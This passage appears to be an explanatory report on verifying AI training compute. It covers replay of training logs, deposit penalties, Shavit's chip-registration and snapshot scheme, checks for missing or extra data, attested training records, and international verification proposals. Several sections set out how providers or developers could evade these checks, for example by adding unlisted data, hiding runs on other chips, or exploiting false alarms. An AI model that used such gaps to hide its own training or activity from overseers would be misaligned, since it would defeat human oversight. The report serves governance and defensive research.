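In Jia and colleagues' untrusted-worker case, where other people's machines do the training, the owner has already chosen the model, the data and the settings. The owner doesn't know whether the worker ran the steps, and replay tests this. A worker may have done more than the log shows, for example by repeating steps after a crash, but this doesn't matter to an owner who pays by the step.

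If the provider charges by the hour, the owner can time the replay. In the OVIG example of outsourced fine-tuning, a replayed segment takes about four minutes, which implies about 33 hours for all 500 segments. A bill for 60 hours on the same type of chip would need an explanation, even if every one passed.

A provider can also save work inside a step. Su and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, leaving out a tenth of each batch and computing with 16-bit numbers after declaring 32-bit ones. They altered 200 of the 1,000 segments in each run, for two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. OVIG rejected all the altered segments and none of the unaltered ones. This is good evidence that replay can confirm the amount of work in each step as well as the number of steps, at least in the segments the verifier opens.

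#### The deposit rule

OVIG adds a financial penalty. The owner sets the payment aside before training, and the provider puts down a deposit. If every sampled segment passes, the provider receives the payment and gets the deposit back. If any fails, the provider loses the payment and pays a penalty out of the deposit, which must at least cover the fee of the committee that did the replay.

Su and colleagues derive a condition under which honest work pays better than cheating:

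(p − h) × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance that the check catches the cheating, h is the chance that it rejects an honest run, R is the payment and L is the penalty. S is what the provider saves by cheating, and V is anything else it gains if the owner accepts the altered model. The left side is the extra loss a cheating provider can expect compared with an honest one, and the right side is its expected gain. Solving for the penalty gives the smallest sufficient deposit:

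L > (S + (1 − p) × V) ÷ (p − h) − R

No deposit is large enough if the check is as likely to reject an honest run as an altered one.

In one row of their results, the committee replays 5 per cent of the 2,000-step segments, or 25 out of 500. Its fee is $6.20, and the provider has to deposit $493.09. All the deposits in that set of results fit a simple formula:

deposit ≈ $24.34 ÷ share of segments replayed + committee's fee

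For this row, $24.34 ÷ 0.05 + $6.20 comes to about $493. The $24.34 is close to the price of the whole training run, which is about $23 at the hourly rate their figures imply. Dividing by 0.05, the share replayed, makes sense if the provider altered only one segment, because the committee would then have a 5 per cent chance of drawing it. The deposit therefore seems to be set for the cheating that is hardest to catch.

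That is far more than a claim about compute requires. Suppose the owner pays $30 and h is 0.5 per cent, the value Su and colleagues use. A provider who skips a tenth of the segments saves about $2.30, and the committee catches the provider about 93 per cent of the time. Even without a deposit, the left side of the condition is (0.93 − 0.005) × $30, or about $28, which is twelve times the saving.

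The deposit matters more when the provider wants to tamper with the model. Altering one segment saves almost nothing, so the provider's gain is V. With the $493 deposit, the left side is (0.05 − 0.005) × $523, or about $24, so the deposit deters the provider only if the tampering is worth less than about $25 to it.

An honest provider also loses $523 each time the check wrongly rejects a run. If that happens to 0.5 per cent of honest runs, the average loss is about $2.60 per run. That is more than a tenth of the cost of training, and the provider would presumably add it to the price.

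The rule assumes that the provider will choose whatever brings the highest expected payoff, and that a majority of the committee, three members out of five in the example, is honest. A saboteur who doesn't care about money would ignore the deposit, and three corrupt members could approve anything. Su and colleagues tested the replay on real models, but they only calculated the deposits and didn't test whether deposits change anyone's behaviour.

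### Limiting what a developer may train

A regulator with a limit on operations faces the opposite problem. The developer may have done other runs, started the logged run from a model that had already taken a lot of compute to train, or used a lot of compute to generate training text. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, much of the compute can go into attempts that never lead to an update. The formula above counts only the tokens that went through training steps, so the rule would have to specify what else counts.

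Shavit's 2023 scheme for enforcing such limits begins with the chips and works as follows:

1. **Register the chips.** In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international body would follow each chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who owns what.
2. **Save snapshots.** At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware stores a hash of it on the chip, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the regulator trusts.
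3. **Keep a log of every run.** Small runs need logs too, because otherwise the regulator can't tell whether a snapshot came from a small run or a large one. The firmware can also store a hash of the planned data and settings at the start, before anyone knows which weights the snapshots will contain.
4. **Inspect a random sample of chips.** Inspectors compare the serial numbers with the directory, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
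5. **Ask for the matching logs.** For each snapshot, the developer supplies the training log that leads to it, which Shavit calls a training transcript.
6. **Replay selected segments.** The isolated cluster described earlier replays some segments and checks whether the logged training would have produced the snapshot.
7. **Apply the rule.** The regulator now knows which run the snapshot came from and can check its total compute, its data or the abilities of the finished model.

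Replay confirms the developer's explanation of a snapshot. The upper bound on compute comes from the directory and the inspections, which make it risky for a developer to leave out a run. Each new run must also start from weights that a public generator produces from a short seed, so a developer can't present the continuation of a long run as a separate small one.

#### How many chips to inspect

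Shavit's estimates assume one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that spent the past 30 days on a run then has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one snapshot of it. If the run occupies a share c of the owner's chips all year, n inspections find evidence with probability

1 − (1 − 0.95 × c)^n

A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year at peak speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, c is 4 per cent, and 60 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. A run the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, needs only ten H100s for a year. Finding it among 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections, or nearly a quarter of the stock. The scheme is therefore practical only for very large runs. Real training runs below peak speed and so occupies more chips, which makes a run easier to find than calculated here.

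Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run doesn't show a violation. The developer could have stopped there. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations would therefore have to design its inspections for a limit of half that number.

For runs of 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

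#### Gaps in the scheme

Many chips already in use lack the security features the firmware needs. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, and different training programs put them in different places. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell neural-network training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The regulator could then conclude only that the monitored chips hadn't taken part in a forbidden run.

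Shavit presented the scheme as an untested design with unsolved problems. He suggested that companies could begin by publishing hashes of the logs for their large runs. This would give everyone practice, but it wouldn't rule out undisclosed training runs.

### Checking a log for missing and extra data

Choi and colleagues worked on the part of Shavit's scheme that tests whether a log is true. They ran two sets of experiments on language models. In one, they trained GPT-2 on web text in 18 segments, which let them alter the training and see whether their checks detected the changes. In the other, they looked in published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, for the memorization pattern described earlier. EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, had released the exact order of the training data.

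The test for missing examples, described earlier, is useful against a trainer who overstates its work, because a client can use it to clear most honest segments with little compute and replay only the rest.

Extra data is the greater concern for a regulator, because training on unlisted text uses unlisted compute. Choi and colleagues chose the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run and added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more text from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorization test did not detect the addition, since a verifier can measure memorization only for examples it knows about. But the weights moved noticeably further in the altered segment, which showed up as a spike in a plot of the distances between checkpoints. Replaying the segment with only the listed data then produced different weights from those in the log.

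To recognise a spike, the verifier has to know how far the weights should move. It may have to replay several segments and use them to estimate the expected movement in the others. It could still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

That weakness is less serious for a limit on compute than for a ban on certain data. Adding 5 per cent to one of 18 segments increases the compute of the whole run by less than 0.3 per cent. To go far over a limit, a developer would have to add data to much of the run, and a few random replays would probably expose the additions. But small alterations can greatly change what a model does. When Su and colleagues tested a version of the memorization check against attempts to change particular predictions, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

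The evidence also comes from small runs. By the rule of thumb, the GPT-2 run took about 1/38,000 as much compute as the main stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model. All these checks apply only to a run the developer has disclosed, so they can't reveal a different run on other chips.

### An attested record of every step

*Training Witnesses*, the September 2026 system by Liu and Sharma, gives the verifier evidence about every update. Its program signs an entry for each update as it happens and immediately replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. An ordinary log with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps gives no evidence about the 999 sets of weights in between unless the verifier replays the segment.

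To check a claim about compute, the verifier can use the signed record to count the updates, then multiply by the declared batch size to get the number of tokens. It can detect an unrecorded update between two entries, because that would break the chain of hashes. The verifier also knows the complete starting state, so the trainer can't leave out earlier training of the same model. Together these let the verifier put an upper bound on the training between a given start and a given model, which it can't do just by replaying a sample of segments.

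Extra data inside a recorded update wouldn't break the chain, so the program has to detect it by replay. If it replays 1 per cent of the updates, the probability that it misses all k altered ones is 0.99^k. It would miss a single altered update 99 per cent of the time, but it would miss all of 300 altered updates only about 5 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma found detection rates very close to their theoretical predictions. Their system also detected added data much more reliably than the statistical method of Choi and colleagues.

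Anyone with access to the training data can also use the record to check whether a particular text was used in training. This could help a regulator whose rule covers both the size of a run and its data.

All of this still depends on the trainer not tampering with the checking program. That assumption may be reasonable for Liu and Sharma, who want to make research results more trustworthy and have set up a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certified training runs. A government with physical control of the machines would be a much stronger opponent, so Shavit's scheme relies on physical inspection.

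For the largest model Liu and Sharma tested, split across two GPUs, training time rose by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, so developers might be reluctant to use the current version for a frontier run. It also covers only one run at a time and provides no evidence about what the developer's other chips were doing.

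### Proposals for international agreements

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify, now or soon, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and running models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that verification at data centres could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One design they discuss uses a data centre that both sides have checked.

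Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a more detailed proposal in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). In this proposal, devices attached to the network cables in a data centre record what goes into and out of the AI servers. The verifier receives only signed hashes of these records, and the developer keeps the contents. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and the developer has to load them into a secure facility. Computers supplied by each side repeat the work, and the two sides compare the results.

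As in a proof-of-learning, the developer is committed to the records before the verifier chooses which to check. But the records come from equipment on the cables, so the developer has less control over what they include. This helps establish an upper bound on compute, but it still fails if a data centre is hidden from the verifier, a problem that Cankaya treats as important but outside the design.

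Cankaya also doubts that total compute is the right thing to verify. Two runs of the same size can produce very different models, and knowing the total is little help in judging whether a developer has broken a rule on what a model may do. The proposed system therefore captures evidence about each workload. That would be much more informative than a total, but it requires far more monitoring.

The complete system exists only as a working draft. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* (2026), which explains the design to a wider audience, repeats Cankaya's own warning that many parts still need extensive work.

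#### Inference first or training first

Researchers disagree about whether to verify training now or start by verifying inference (running a finished model to produce answers). In the discussion of the online version of the *System Overview*, Cankaya favours starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

The main argument for this order is that inference is easier to repeat, because the weights stay fixed and each answer depends on a fairly small input. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya reproduced inference results bit for bit across several types of Nvidia GPU, using software that imitates the order of operations on the original chip. The original computation didn't have to run in a slower, deterministic mode.

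FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to the report, inference verification could also show users and auditors that they are dealing with the model that evaluators tested, and could help developers detect tampering by their own staff. The report lists evidence about training compute as a direction for future research, and notes that many of the methods discussed at the meeting aren't ready for large-scale use.

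Verified inference might restrict training directly. *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training?* (2026) suggests that strict measures to limit chips to inference could delay forbidden training by a year or more, though developers could probably work around weaker measures.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*, argue that tools for verifying training have to exist before negotiations begin, because states won't make serious commitments that nobody can check. They propose cryptographic proofs of how much compute a training run used and which rules its data followed, without revealing the data. They aim for an overhead below 10 per cent. They say earlier systems of this kind handle only inference or light fine-tuning, for models of up to about 13 billion weights.

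Shavit gives another reason to check training. Once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary hardware. Auditing the finished model doesn't solve this, and it can't measure how much compute went into the model.

Critics of early training verification object that it is much harder than it sounds. One commenter on Cankaya's draft points out that exact replay needs every part of the software to behave deterministically, and that any update can break it. The commenter adds that each training step depends on the state left by the steps before it, so checking even a sample takes a lot of computation. Checkpoints largely solve the second problem, because they save the state and let a verifier start in the middle of a run. But each checkpoint of the smaller Olmo model takes up 84 gigabytes of storage, compared with a few pages of text for a typical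 question to a chatbot.

The objection about software is now somewhat weaker for training on a single type of chip, because several developers make such training deterministic. It is still serious when an inspector has to replay the work on different chips or years later.

False alarms are a harder problem. Even a well-calibrated check will sometimes reject an honest log. A client can settle such a case by replaying more segments. Between rival governments, a false alarm could look like a broken treaty, and if false alarms are common, a cheating government can blame a technical fault. Cankaya proposes measuring the typical errors beforehand and agreeing on a series of further investigations that ends in a finding of either error or intent, but nobody has yet worked out that procedure in detail.

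#### Accounting for the chips

For an upper bound on compute, the regulator has a use for both kinds of verification. Chip time that demonstrably went into inference can't also have gone into training:

unexplained time = total chip time − verified training − verified inference − verified idle time

Suppose the regulator confirms that the developer with 1,000 H100s used 214,000 GPU-hours for the logged training and another 7 million for inference, but can't verify that any of the remaining time was idle. That leaves about 1.5 million GPU-hours, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed of the Olmo run, or seven more runs of the same size. To get a tighter bound, the regulator has to account for more of the chips' time, since replaying more segments of the logged run wouldn't help.
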